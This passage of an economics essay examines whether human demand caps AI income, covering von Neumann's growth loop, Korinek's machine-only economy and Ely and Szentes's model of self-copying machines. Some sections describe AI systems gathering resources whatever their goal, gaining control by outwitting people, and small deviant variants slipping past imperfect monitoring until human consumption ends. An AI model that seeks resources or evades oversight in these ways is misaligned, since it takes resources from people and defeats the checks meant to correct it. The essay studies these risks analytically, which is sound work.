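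Whether revenue also grows depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. An elasticity of 1 means that a 1% fall in price raises purchases by about 1%. If the elasticity is a constant *ε*, revenue is proportional to *p*<sup>1 − *ε*</sup>, where *p* is the price. The next table applies this to a 90% fall in price.

| Price elasticity | Amount bought | Revenue |
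|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | about a third of the old level |
| 1 | 10 times as much | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | 3.2 times the old level |

In these terms, satiation means that the elasticity drops well below 1 once a product is cheap enough. AI companies would then lose revenue when competition forced them to cut prices.

Light is the example behind the satiation argument, but it gives the argument less support than it seems to. Imas writes that the price of light fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s and that people obviously did not use 40,000 times as much. But Fouquet and Pearson (2015), in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, found that total consumption of light in Britain did grow about 40,000-fold from 1800 to 2000, while its price fell 3,000-fold, so real spending on light rose about thirteenfold. The comparison does not isolate the effect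 of price, because Britain also had many more people by 2000, and richer ones, but it does show that a vast fall in price need not shrink an industry's revenue.

Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014) cites an estimate by Jeff Tsao and colleagues at Sandia that the world has spent about 0.72% of its GDP on light for 300 years. If so, light's share of the economy stayed small and steady even as light got cheaper, and its revenue grew in line with GDP. An AI industry that followed the same path would earn more as its customers' economy grew, but its income would not grow faster than that economy.

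Satiation may also come late. Fouquet (2014), in *Long run demand for energy services*, studied heating, transport and lighting in the United Kingdom over two centuries and found that demand generally became more responsive to income and price as the country developed, then later became less so. This suggests that even if demand for AI work is highly elastic today, it may not stay so after further large price cuts. AI has far more uses than light, which should delay satiation, but the history of lighting can't tell us by how much.

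In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, Garicano (2025) later modelled a case in which computing power earns nothing. Income in the model goes to whatever is scarce, so the result depends on how the available computing power compares with the stock of problems that AI could be paid to solve. If problems are plentiful, computing power commands a price. If there is more computing power than there are problems, and AI can work without human help, some computers stand idle and the price falls to zero. AI does most of the work, and the owners of the scarce problems collect the income. If each task still needs a person, perhaps because somebody has to take legal responsibility, the income goes to workers instead. Garicano thinks radiology is still in this position, with high demand for radiologists even though AI has beaten them on some tests.

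Entrepreneurs can add to the stock of problems, but this costs money because somebody has to turn a vague need into a task that AI can attempt, supply the data, check the result and make it safe to pay for. Suppose a solved problem is worth 1 and AI solves 80% of those it attempts, so an attempt is worth 0.8 on average. If preparing a task costs 0.5, computing power earns the remaining 0.3. If preparation costs 0.8 or more, nobody prepares new tasks, and surplus computing power again earns nothing.

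Investment in this model consists of preparing new tasks, and it continues as long as it is profitable. Garicano takes the amount of computing power as given and assumes that a solved problem is worth the same however many others have been solved, so the model leaves out satiation. He doesn't say who has the problems. They could belong to AI systems as easily as to people, if those systems could pay, and every such problem would help keep the price of computing power above zero. His model therefore limits AI income when paid work for AI runs out, whether or not weak human demand is the cause.

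### Spending on what only people can supply

AI income could also stay small because people grow richer and spend the extra money on services provided by other people. In *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, the economics writer Tim Harford (2025) observes that the parts of the economy that people value but cannot easily make more productive tend to take a growing share of spending. Farming and manufacturing became far more productive, and people now spend a larger share of their money on healthcare, education and restaurant meals. Another doubling of farm productivity, he writes, would barely show up in GDP.

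Suppose people spend 50 on goods made by AI and 50 on services they want from other people. The price of the AI goods then falls to a tenth of what it was, and people buy three times as many. They now spend 15 on AI goods and have 85 left for human services. AI produces three times as much as before, but its share of spending has dropped from 50% to 15%. A strong taste for human-made things can therefore reduce AI's share without any unemployment or lack of purchasing power. It even works against the collapse on Imas's island, because money spent on human services becomes wages that people can spend again.

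How far this could go depends on whether AI can offer something close enough to the human version. Dominic Coey (2025) points out that innovation affects how close AI can get. A streamed concert is a poor substitute for a live one, but developers have a strong incentive to make AI products that compete better with services people now buy from each other. If they succeed, spending could move back towards AI.

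Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, concludes that labour's share of income tends to zero. He assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power will grow without bound. He separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't have to. His examples of bottleneck work are energy and food production, while the arts and hospitality might be supplementary. Machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but their pay won't exceed the cost of having a computer do the same work.

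That cap on wages drives the result. Let *H* be the computing power needed to reproduce everything that human workers do, and *Q* the computing power the economy has. Once machines can do all the bottleneck work, labour's share of income is at most

*H / (Q + H)*

Workers get no more than 10% of income when *Q* is nine times *H*, and no more than 1% when it is 99 times *H*. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the world's computers combined perform about 10²¹. By those estimates, reproducing eight billion brains would take at least 80,000 times the world's present computing power. He also cites an eventual maximum of 10⁵⁴ operations a second, which would make the human share negligible.

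This is a serious challenge to anyone who expects human-made goods to hold AI's share of income down forever. Restrepo considers the objection that some services need a human touch. He answers that enough computing power could make up for its absence, and asks whether a parent would keep a sick child from the best AI doctor because it lacked that touch. The example is persuasive for medicine, where people mainly want the result, but less so for a wedding speech or a football match, where people may mainly want a person to be doing it. If no amount of computing power could replace the person, the cap on pay would disappear. Labour could then keep a lasting share of income, provided people's spending on such things kept pace with their incomes. Restrepo excludes this case by assumption, so his result doesn't show how large the demand for such things would be.

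Wages also need not fall when labor's share of income does. In Restrepo's model, total wages end up at least as high as before AI, as long as computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. Workers could keep producing the old way, so nobody could hire them for less in total. They would therefore still have money to spend while AI output grew far beyond what they bought, whereas on Imas's island wages disappear.

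Restrepo does not explain why anybody would keep paying for more computing power. He assumes that it grows, and in his model markets always use all of it. AI systems do not own income or choose purchases. The earnings go to the owners of computing power, whom he expects to be people unless governments treat it as a public resource. If those owners already had everything they wanted, one could ask of his model, as Luxemburg asked Tugan, whom the growing output is for.

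### The Citrini scenario and its critics

CitriniResearch's memo *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (February 2026) brought this debate to a wide public. Its scenario ends with US unemployment at 10.2% and share prices 38% below their peak. Each round of layoffs pays for better AI, which allows more layoffs, even though every company is acting sensibly, much as in the layoff trap.

The layoffs hit well-paid people hardest. The memo puts the top tenth of earners at more than half of US consumer spending, so their job losses do unusual damage. They also live off savings for two or three quarters before cutting back, so the problem stays hidden until it is well advanced. Labour's share of GDP falls from 56% to 46% in four years. A shift of that size would cut consumption by 6% of GDP before any further effects, using the spending rates from the first example in this section (90% for workers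 and 30% for owners). Investment would have to make up the difference.

CitriniResearch calls the missing purchasing power "Ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy. This is wrong if taken literally, because all output in the accounts is somebody's income. The idea makes more sense as a claim that owners receive the income and spend too little of it. Robert Reich raised the same worry in *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?* (July 2026), asking where consumer demand would come from as the middle class contracts.

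Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, replied within days. Its report, by Frank Flight, argued that higher productivity lowers prices, so people can afford more. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, summarises the main objection, which is that the scenario happens only if labour income collapses and the owners of capital spend nothing. In practice, the owners would reinvest their profits, pay them out, spend them or lose them to tax.

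The first half of this reply is weaker than it sounds, because lower prices do little for someone who has lost most of their income. The second half overstates what a slump requires, since output in Imas's model falls by almost half even though owners spend 20% of their extra income. But Citadel Securities is right to insist on reinvestment, which could replace all the missing demand if firms found enough worth building.

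Flight also expected the cost of computing to slow the replacement of workers. Replacing office workers on the scale of the scenario would take vastly more computing power, which would drive up its price, and companies would stop replacing people once machines cost more than workers. Restrepo's cap on wages follows from the same comparison of costs. Scarce computing power would protect some jobs, but it would also bring AI suppliers high prices and good revenue, and the protection would weaken as they built more capacity. Flight's evidence that job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% in a year counts against the memo's timetable more than against its mechanism.

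Some commentators defended the memo's scenario by citing the "Engels' pause", the economist Robert Allen's name for a period in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries when British output per person grew while wages stagnated. The episode shows that workers can miss out on the gains from new machines for decades, but British output kept growing throughout, so stagnant wages did not cause the collapse in demand that the scenario predicts.

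The memo's account of AI companies does not fit the ceiling argument neatly. In its scenario, shops and software firms suffer while the largest data-centre builders keep spending $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter and chipmakers report record sales. The money comes from wages that other companies have stopped paying, so it can grow only until those companies have no more wages to cut. After that, AI budgets must come from sales. If people are buying less, AI suppliers can keep growing only by finding customers that do not depend on human spending.

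## Models of growth in which machines buy the output

Economists already have a model in which customers do not depend on human spending. The mathematician John von Neumann presented it at a Princeton seminar in 1932. In his model, firms buy only to produce more. His friend Nicholas Kaldor, an economist, arranged the 1945 English translation (Kurz and Salvadori, *Von Neumann, the Classical Economists and Arrow–Debreu*, 2004) and asked a colleague to write a guide for less mathematical readers.

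### Goods made from goods

In *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, von Neumann (1945) considered industries that make goods mainly out of one another's products. Steel, for example, is made with machines that are themselves made of steel. He asked which production methods firms would use, how fast the economy could grow, and what prices and interest rate would result.

To answer this, he made strong simplifying assumptions. He assumed that doubling the inputs of any process doubles its output, and that land, labour and other natural resources never run short. He also assumed that people consume only the necessities workers need to work, which count as inputs, and that all other income goes back into production. Tugan had treated workers' food in much the same way, but he had not worked out how fast his loop could grow or at what prices its firms would trade.

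Let *α* be the growth factor, meaning the ratio of output in one period to output in the period before. An economy can't use more of a good than it has made, so steady growth requires that, for every good,

*output ≥ α × input*

If some of a good is left over, its price is zero. Now let *β* be the interest factor, which is 1 plus the rate of interest. No process can earn more than the going rate for long, because competitors would copy it. So for every process,

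*value of output ≤ β × value of inputs*

Firms don't use a process that earns less than the going rate.

The two factors are equal, as adding up the values shows. Leftover goods are worth nothing, so the value of total output is exactly *α* times the value of total inputs. Firms run only the processes that earn the going rate, so it is also exactly *β* times the value of total inputs. Von Neumann proved that a solution always exists. The common value of *α* and *β* is both the highest growth factor the technology allows and the lowest interest factor at which no process makes an extra profit. It can be below 1, which means the technology uses up more than it produces and the economy shrinks.

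### A loop of robots and steel

Suppose an economy makes only robots and steel. Making one robot takes 0.2 robots and 0.4 units of steel, and making one unit of steel takes 0.9 robots and 0.2 units of steel. Everything wears out within a period. (Von Neumann could also handle durable machines by treating a worn machine as a different good from a new one.) To make 150 robots and 100 units of steel, the economy needs 30 + 90 = 120 robots and 60 + 20 = 80 units of steel. Output of each good is therefore 25% larger than input, and if firms reinvest all of it, the economy grows by 25% every period.

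| | Robots | Steel | Total value, in robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs in period 1 | 120 | 80 | 240 |
| Output in period 1 | 150 | 100 | 300 |
| Output in period 2 | 187.5 | 125 | 375 |

The values in the last column use a steel price of 1.5 robots. At that price, the inputs for a robot cost 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, and the robot sells for 1. The inputs for a unit of steel cost 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2, and the steel sells for 1.5. Robot makers and steel makers both earn 25%. At a steel price of 1, robot makers would earn 67% and steel makers would lose 9%, so firms would leave steel for robots until steel became scarce and its price rose. At a price of 2, robot makers would earn nothing and steel makers would earn 54%, so firms would leave robots for steel.

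The firms can also pay each other. To produce period 2's output, the steel makers need 112.5 robots from the robot makers, who need 75 units of steel from them. At a price of 1.5 robots per unit of steel, the two deliveries are worth the same.

Prices, profit and growth can therefore all exist without consumers. Income in period 1 is 60, which is the 300 of output minus the 240 of inputs. All of it is profit, and all of it is invested. If AI firms ran both trades, their profits would grow by 25% a period while human spending stayed at zero. The demand ceiling does not follow from arithmetic or from competitive markets. Defending it requires showing that real economies lack something von Neumann assumed.

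### What consumption does to the loop

Human consumption slows growth in this model. Suppose the owners spend half of their profit on household robots and steel for their houses. They then reinvest only 270 of the 300, so output in the next period is 337.5 instead of 375, and growth falls from 25% to 12.5%. If they spend the whole profit, growth stops. The return on investment is 25% in every case, but growth reaches that rate only when owners reinvest everything.

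This is the opposite of what happens on Imas's island, where people buy too little and machines stand idle. The two results are compatible because an extra purchase raises output when machines are idle but takes resources away from expansion when every robot and every unit of steel is already in use. Which case applies depends on whether anyone is willing to invest what people don't consume.

Providing what workers need to live also slows growth. If it raised the inputs to every process by 10%, the growth factor would fall from 1.25 to about 1.14. Replacing the workers with machines would speed up growth as long as maintaining the machines took fewer inputs than keeping the workers alive.

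People could consume some things without slowing the loop, such as by-products that no other process needs. Waste heat could warm houses, for example. Such by-products have a price of zero in von Neumann's model, but there might be few of them. *Von Neumann's growth model* (De Martino, Marinari and Romualdi, 2012) reviews results for large networks of processes with randomly chosen inputs and outputs. When there were many more processes than goods, the fastest-growing economy ran only a small fraction of the processes and recycled almost every good, leaving little to consume or throw away.

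Machines can also waste resources. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), AI agents use resources that could otherwise go to human consumption or reinvestment. In the paper's runaway case, agents carry out enormous numbers of transactions, including high-frequency trades and automated lawsuits. Measured GDP soars, but the agents' use of resources grows faster than productivity, leaving less and less for anything else. The paper also has a stable case, in which the agents produce enough to cover both their own resource use and a large rise in human consumption. In the robots-and-steel loop, purchases by machines sustain growth only if they help to make more robots or steel, so a robot that spent its time filing lawsuits would slow growth just as much as one that a family kept as a butler.

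### Korinek's machine-only economy

In von Neumann's model, machines are goods that firms own. The economist Anton Korinek treated them instead as participants in the economy. In *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018), he observed that economics normally describes people as consuming, supplying labour and having preferences, and machines as absorbing investment, supplying capital services and following a technology. But as he told the Darden School of Business, people consume food and machines absorb electricity, "but the basic economic function is the same." He described both as entities that absorb resources to maintain, improve or multiply themselves and that supply something useful to production.

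Whether spending counts as consumption or investment then matters much less. If *N* is the number of machines and *x* the resources each one absorbs, their number in the next period is

*N′ = G(x) × N*

where *G* is a growth function. Human numbers follow an equation of the same form. Machines need no feelings or legal rights for this, only a pattern of behaviour that turns resources into more or better machines.

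Korinek used the term "machine-only" economy for one in which machines produce enough to maintain themselves and nobody else uses any of the output. He called it feasible because his equations have such a solution, and he rejected the view that "humans are necessary to provide demand for goods" as a fallacy. He did not predict that such an economy would arise. His slides also describe economies that people and machines share in many proportions.

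His simplest example has one good and a fixed amount of land, *T*:

*Y = T<sup>α</sup>(A<sub>h</sub>L<sub>h</sub> + A<sub>m</sub>L<sub>m</sub>)<sup>1 − α</sup>*

Here *Y* is output, *L<sub>h</sub>* and *L<sub>m</sub>* are the numbers of people and machines, *A<sub>h</sub>* and *A<sub>m</sub>* are their productivities, and *α* is land's share of income, not a growth factor. The table works through a hypothetical case in which land earns half of all income, a machine does the work of four people, and each machine and each person needs one unit of output to keep going.

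| Who lives on the land | People | Machines | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| People who own the land, with machines | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Machines only | 0 | 4 | 4 |

In the middle row, the land can support a third more people with machines than without them. Wages cover only a quarter of what those people need, and rent from the land covers the rest. Each machine earns just enough for its own upkeep. Korinek remarked that one could call these machines human property or "emancipated but broke" without changing the figures. If machines received the rent instead, people could not live on their wages, and the economy would move towards the bottom row.

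The division of resources therefore depends mainly on who controls whatever is scarce. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) lists several ways machines could gain that control. In a market, they might start out with property, or accumulate it because they are more productive or more patient than people. They might also gain control outside the market by outwitting people or using force. The paper cites computer viruses as programs that already take resources without paying.

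In Korinek's general model, human wages and population shrink towards zero as machines keep getting more productive, with three exceptions. People survive if they keep the rents and machines have no property rights, if machines have no use for the resources that go into human necessities, or if machines depend on some good that only human labour can help to make.

*The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (Korinek, 2019) applied the framework to the US accounts for 2018. It classed consumption, 68% of GDP, as human absorption and investment, 18%, as machine absorption, with government spending shared between the two. Korinek believed this severely understated the machines' share, because most of what they absorb counts as intermediate spending. The figures are a poor measure of production for machines' own sake, because investment includes houses, and much of the rest equips firms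 that sell to people.

A machine-only economy need not make any individual machine rich. *Economic growth given machine intelligence* (Hanson, 2001) models machines that multiply rapidly to meet demand, so the resources available to each one fall quickly. Total AI income could then be huge, with almost all of it spent on upkeep.

### When the ore runs short

Von Neumann's loop can grow forever only because he assumed that natural resources never run short. David Ricardo imagined the same case in an 1814 letter to Malthus, which Kurz and Salvadori quote. He wrote that profits would never fall if Britain could add fertile land whenever it added capital. Because Britain could not, he expected food to become more expensive, which would raise wages and reduce profits.

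The robots-and-steel loop faces a similar problem if each unit of steel also takes a ton of iron ore and the mines can supply only 1,000 tons a period. At first there is more ore than steel makers can use, so it costs nothing. After ten periods of 25% growth, steel output has risen from 100 to 931 units, and an eleventh would take 1,164 tons of ore. Steel makers now have to bid against each other for ore. If competition eliminates the profits of both steel and robot makers, a unit of steel costs 2 robots and a ton of ore costs 0.7 robots. The mine owner then receives 700 robots' worth of income each period, the entire net income of the loop.

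Human demand can matter again once there is no ore for further expansion, because reinvestment no longer absorbs all the profit. If the mine owner is a person who buys household robots and steel houses, production continues with a human consumer at the end of the chain. If the owner saves the money and nobody else borrows it, part of the output goes unsold. Machines that owned the mines could instead spend the income on maintaining more machines than production needed. This happens in the bottom row of the land example, where the last machine adds only half as much to output as it uses.

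Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, likewise concluded that once machines can do all work and firms can produce them cheaply enough, the economy can grow exponentially without further inventions, unless something essential is in fixed supply. In that case, the fixed input eventually limits growth, real wages fall, and the input's owners collect the gains. If land is the limit and other inputs are poor substitutes for it, long-run growth depends on how quickly people or machines find ways to get more out of each piece of land. In slides from 2021, Korinek named land and energy as the main essential inputs in fixed supply.

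Such limits could still leave room for a lot of growth. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other, to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. It finds that physical output would double roughly every year. In Forethought's interview about this estimate, *How fast is post-AGI growth*, the researcher argues that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier but that thermodynamics does limit the speed of physical growth. Even a distant limit would arrive quickly if output doubled every year, because output would be about a million times larger after 20 years.

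The estimate depends on robots doing all the physical work, which they are far from doing today. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with production doubling every six months. The current supply of high-precision reducers, a type of gearing, would limit production to about 500,000 robots a year, though Epoch AI expects suppliers to raise that limit as demand grows. Until robots can make such parts and run the mines and power stations needed to produce them, the loop will have to buy from firms that employ people.

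### Separate markets for strong and weak agents

In Korinek's model, people and machines compete for the same land. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a different reason why powerful AI agents might end up trading only with each other. In its model, a fixed amount of money passes between agents. Each agent spends constant shares of its money on its own products and on those of others, and cares only about its average benefit per period over the very long run.

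With two agents, buying from the other is worthwhile only if it at least doubles the benefit of each dollar. Suppose an agent gets *a* per dollar from its own products and *b* per dollar from the other agent's. It spends a share *p* of its money on the other agent, which spends a share *q* of its own money in return. The first agent's long-run benefit is

*V = q[pb + (1 − p)a] / (p + q)*

If one agent buys nothing while the other spends everything on it (*q* = 1), the first agent ends up with all the money and a benefit of *a*. If both agents spend everything on each other, each holds half the money on average, and the first agent's benefit is *b*/2. Trade is therefore better for the first agent only if *b* is at least twice *a*.

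Cai and colleagues then consider two powerful AI agents and two less capable humans. Every buyer gets more for a dollar from either AI agent than from either human. The AI agents therefore never buy from the humans, and money the humans spend on AI never returns to them. Humans who kept buying from the AI agents would eventually run out of money, so in equilibrium the humans trade only with each other.

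This gives a possible reason for a closed AI-to-AI market, but it assumes that prices never change. If money drained away from the humans, they would normally cut their prices until a dollar bought more from them than from an AI agent. The model rules this out by fixing the benefit of every dollar. It also treats products as interchangeable, so the humans can't specialise in whatever the AI agents find least worth doing. Because the model counts only the distant future, a human who gained from AI for a century and then ran out of money would rank no better off than one who never gained at all. Cai and colleagues list separate products, a growing money supply and some weight on the near term as future work, and each could restore trade between the groups.

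Even if the two markets separated, the humans would be safe only because nothing in the model is scarce. If both groups needed the same land or electricity, the AI agents could outbid the humans without selling them anything.

### Who would start the loop

None of these models explains why anyone would put the first robots and steel into such a loop. Von Neumann assumed, as Tugan had, that owners reinvest everything, and Kurz and Salvadori borrow the phrase "mere investing machines" for such people. Imas's satiated owners build no more machines, an outcome the same technology also allows.

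Owners who do want to consume might still run a loop for a long time. De Martino and colleagues mention results called turnpike theorems, which show that the best long-run plans for an economy of this kind stay close to its path of fastest growth. They are named after the motorway that a driver on a long trip does best to take for most of the way, even if it is not on the direct route. A family saving for its great-grandchildren might therefore reinvest nearly everything for decades. The economy would look like a closed loop during that time, but the demand ceiling would still hold because the family would be reinvesting for later human consumption.

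Machines might also reinvest for reasons of their own. Korinek repeats an argument by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom that a sufficiently intelligent system will try to gather resources whatever its final goal, because they are useful for almost any goal. This would give machines the motive to reinvest that Tugan's loop lacked, but it is a prediction about their behavior that the growth models don't test.

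A loop may not need many willing investors. Suppose one owner reinvests all profit and grows at 25% a period, while everyone else consumes half of their profit and grows at 12.5%. If the first owner starts with 1% of all capital, it will hold half of it after about 44 periods. Patience, which is on Korinek's list, could therefore shift control towards machines even if most owners behaved like ordinary people. But the patient owner has to keep its earnings the whole time, so heirs who preferred to spend the money, or a heavy enough tax, would end the process. An AI system could stay patient for longer than a human family, but only if it controlled the profits to begin with.

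## A market model in which self-copying machines end human consumption

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, the economists Ely and Szentes (2024) describe a market that ends up making only machines, although AI never controls any profits. In their model, people own every firm and all the electricity, and they decide how much of it each machine gets. The machines own nothing and want nothing, but they build new machines and load their own software onto them. If a copying error makes one machine build slightly more machines than the others do, its descendants multiply faster. Ely and Szentes ask whether market prices would stop this spread.

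### How software divides the output

Hardware (*H*) and electricity (*E*) together make output, *F*(*H*, *E*). A unit of output can become either a consumption good or a new unit of hardware. Hardware lasts one period, so the economy has to replace all of it every time. Natural resources limit electricity to 1 unit a period. People therefore consume

*C = F(H, 1) − H*

The efficient amount of hardware is the amount that maximizes *C*. Each additional unit raises output by its marginal product but takes one unit of output to replace, so the economy should add hardware until the marginal product falls to 1.

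Each firm runs one machine, made up of a unit of hardware and its software. The firm chooses how much electricity to buy, but the software determines what the machine makes. The machine first makes *h* copies of itself, then uses the remaining power to make consumption goods. If the power runs out before the copies are finished, it makes no consumption goods. The efficient setting is *h* = 1, because the machine then replaces itself exactly once.

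The table applies a simple production formula, *F* = 4*HE*/(*H* + *E*), with electricity fixed at 1.

| | Efficient economy | Machine-only economy |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1 | 3 |
| Output | 2 | 3 |
| New hardware | 1 | 3 |
| Consumption | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal product of hardware | 1 | 0.25 |
| Price of electricity | 1 | 0 |

The machine-only economy produces more, but it needs all its output to replace its hardware. The last unit of hardware adds only a quarter of the output needed to replace it.

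The formula relaxes one of the paper's technical assumptions, that the first bit of hardware is infinitely productive (here its marginal product is 4), but both outcomes still exist. Ely and Szentes define the machine-only equilibrium by the condition *F*(*H*, 1) = *H*, which holds here at *H* = 3 because 4 × 3/(3 + 1) = 3. Each machine gets a third of a unit of electricity, just enough to make one copy. Their definition also sets *h* at the most that one machine could produce, which is 4 here, and makes both machines and electricity free.

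### Prices when buyers can read the software

If buyers can read the software exactly, each version can have its own price. In the efficient economy, a firm buys one unit of electricity at a price of 1. Its machine makes one copy of itself, which covers the cost of the machine, and one consumption good, which covers the cost of the electricity.

Suppose a copying error then produces a machine that makes 1.1 copies, and that such machines sell for nothing. A firm that ran one would spend 1 on electricity and get 0.9 consumption goods and some worthless machines. It would also lose money if it used more or less electricity, so it leaves the machine unplugged and the error dies out.

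If the faulty machines sold for 1, like the others, firms would break even by running them, and the error would spread. Supply and demand don't guarantee a lower price, because nobody makes faulty machines in the efficient equilibrium and many prices would keep demand for them at zero. Ely and Szentes therefore prove that readable software makes a stable, efficient market possible, but not that every such market is stable.

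### Why small errors escape

At the opposite extreme, buyers know nothing about the software, so all machines have the same price and get the same power. Any machine that makes more than one copy of itself therefore spreads in the efficient economy. The machine-only economy is stable because no machine there has enough power to make more than one copy, whatever its software.

In the main case, buyers get an imperfect signal. Before they buy a machine, they see how many copies its maker produced, plus a random error of at most *a* in either direction. Ordinary machines make one copy each, so their readings lie between 1 − *a* and 1 + *a*. A faulty machine with a reading in that range looks ordinary and gets the ordinary amount of power. Ely and Szentes then assume the worst for the others, that firms destroy every machine whose reading is too high. A lineage that makes *h* copies still grows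 each period by a factor of at least

*h × G(1 + a − h)*

where *G*(*x*) is the probability that the error is no greater than *x*.

Suppose errors range from −0.1 to 0.1, with small errors the most common and the probability falling in a straight line to zero at both ends.

| Copies made | Chance of detection | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1.005 | 0.1% | 1.004 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 1.02 | 2% | 0.9996 |
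| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.92 |
| 1.1 | 50% | 0.55 |

The market eliminates large deviations but not small ones. Halving a deviation halves the number of extra copies but cuts the chance of detection to a quarter, so a small enough deviation always gains more than it loses. More accurate signals narrow the range of deviations that can spread, but some small ones always can. Ely and Szentes conclude that the efficient economy is always unstable and that only the machine-only economy is stable.

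They describe this as a consequence of even the slightest lack of transparency. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey for economists, summarises the result similarly. But the proof also requires the probability density of the errors to be continuous, which makes errors close to the maximum very rare. If all errors between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, firms would detect a machine that made 1.01 copies 5% of the time, and its lineage would shrink by 4% a period. Halving the deviation would only halve the chance of detection. If prices made firms leave detected machines idle, the efficient economy would be stable despite the noise.

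The theorem therefore depends on how fast the chance of detection falls as deviations get smaller. For literal copying errors, that chance need not fall at all, because a firm can compare a file with a reference copy and find any changed character, even if nobody understands the software. This comparison would not work if AI systems trained their successors, because each new system would differ from the last anyway. Ely and Szentes's assumption about noise is more plausible in that case, and they mention AI-assisted training as a present-day example of what they have in mind.

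### From one error to zero consumption

The theorem compares equilibria and does not trace a path from one to the other. A single small error may do little harm. If owners can scrap surplus machines at no cost, they leave the extra machines unplugged, and consumption in the example above is (2 − √*h*)² units when each machine makes *h* copies. That is 0.99 units when machines make 1.01 copies, 0.90 when they make 1.1, 0.34 when they make two and zero when they make four. (Ely and Szentes mostly leave out free scrapping, but they expect it to make no qualitative difference.) Consumption reaches zero only after a long series of errors, each of which spreads because it produces slightly more copies than the current standard.

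The series can continue because buyers consider a reading normal if the machines now in use could have produced it. Once most machines make 1.01 copies, readings of up to 1.11 look normal. A regulator could stop this with a fixed limit, even with no better information than the market has. If it always scrapped machines with readings above 1.1, machines that made about 1.01 copies would multiply fastest, as the previous table shows, and any that made more would lose ground to them. The drift would end there, with consumption about 1% below the efficient level.

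The theorem also does not specify how long the process takes. At the fastest rate in the table, a faulty lineage that began as one machine in a million would need about 2,800 generations to become as common as the ordinary machines. If the signal were ten times as accurate, the lineage would need about 100 times as long. If errors could be as large as 1 in either direction, a lineage that made about 1.5 copies could reach that point in 50 generations.

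How long this takes in years depends on the length of a generation. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), which presents a later evolutionary model, assumes that a generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year. With three-month cycles, 2,800 generations would take 700 years and 50 would take about 12. Accurate monitoring could therefore matter a lot in practice even if it cannot make the efficient economy stable.

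### What the owners could still do

People own the firms and the electricity throughout, so the result does not depend on AI acquiring property and holds even though humans own all the capital. In Korinek's machine-only economy, people lose out when machines get the rent from scarce land. In this model, people keep the scarce resource, but it becomes worthless to them because no machine they can buy will turn it into anything they want.

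Humans are still in a stronger position than this outcome suggests. In the machine-only economy, a firm makes zero profit however much electricity it uses, so it would lose nothing by switching its machine off. The machines keep running only because their owners are indifferent between running them and switching them off.

Owners would also gain a great deal from a single machine they knew to be efficient. Electricity is free, so in the example they could give that machine a whole unit of it and receive one consumption good every period. Anyone who could write, recover or recognise the original software would have a very profitable business. Ely and Szentes rule this out by assuming that people cannot change the software or identify it with certainty. But real firms keep old versions of their programs, and regularly reinstalling a trusted version would prevent small errors from accumulating.

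The Ely and Szentes model describes how production could stop serving people, but because prices in its machine-only equilibrium are zero, it offers no example of AI firms getting rich by selling to each other. In von Neumann's loop, robots and steel have positive prices, and the firms that make them earn profits without any consumers. In Ely and Szentes's equilibrium, machines build machines, but sales revenue and profit are both zero. AI activity has outgrown human demand in physical terms, while AI income in money is no higher than human spending. The economy also stops growing at three units of hardware because the supply of electricity is fixed.

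### Objections and later models

The economist Tyler Cowen had asked for a model of this kind in the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a reply to Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who had argued that selection probably favours AIs. Cowen wanted a formal model to include the facts that people copy and recommend the AIs that please them and that they can use contracts to give AIs incentives.

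When the paper appeared, he welcomed it in a Marginal Revolution post named after it, *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, and suggested three changes. The first was to drop the assumption that doubling all inputs doubles output, because rising costs would make it harder for machines to keep multiplying. This change would probably not help people much. The electricity supply is fixed, so each additional machine is already less productive, and higher costs could reduce the number of machines without changing what they make.

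His second suggestion was a wider range of contracts. A contract cannot motivate the machines in this model, since they have no goals, but it might influence AI systems that respond to rewards. His third was to consider machines that multiply at the expense of other kinds of machine rather than people. The machines in the model already compete for electricity, but those that make the most copies still win. More varied machines might limit each other's growth, though the survivors would not necessarily serve people.

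In *The Selfish Machine*, philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich develop Cowen's point about pleasing people. They compare the selection of AI systems to domestication, in which intelligent breeders choose traits such as docility and obedience. They doubt that even ruthless market competition would favour selfish AI under these conditions, although they agree that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision could be very dangerous. The owners in Ely and Szentes's model also choose which machines to run, but they cannot select against a difference they do not notice. A breeder who kept records over many generations could notice a slow drift, but buyers in the model see only one reading for each machine.

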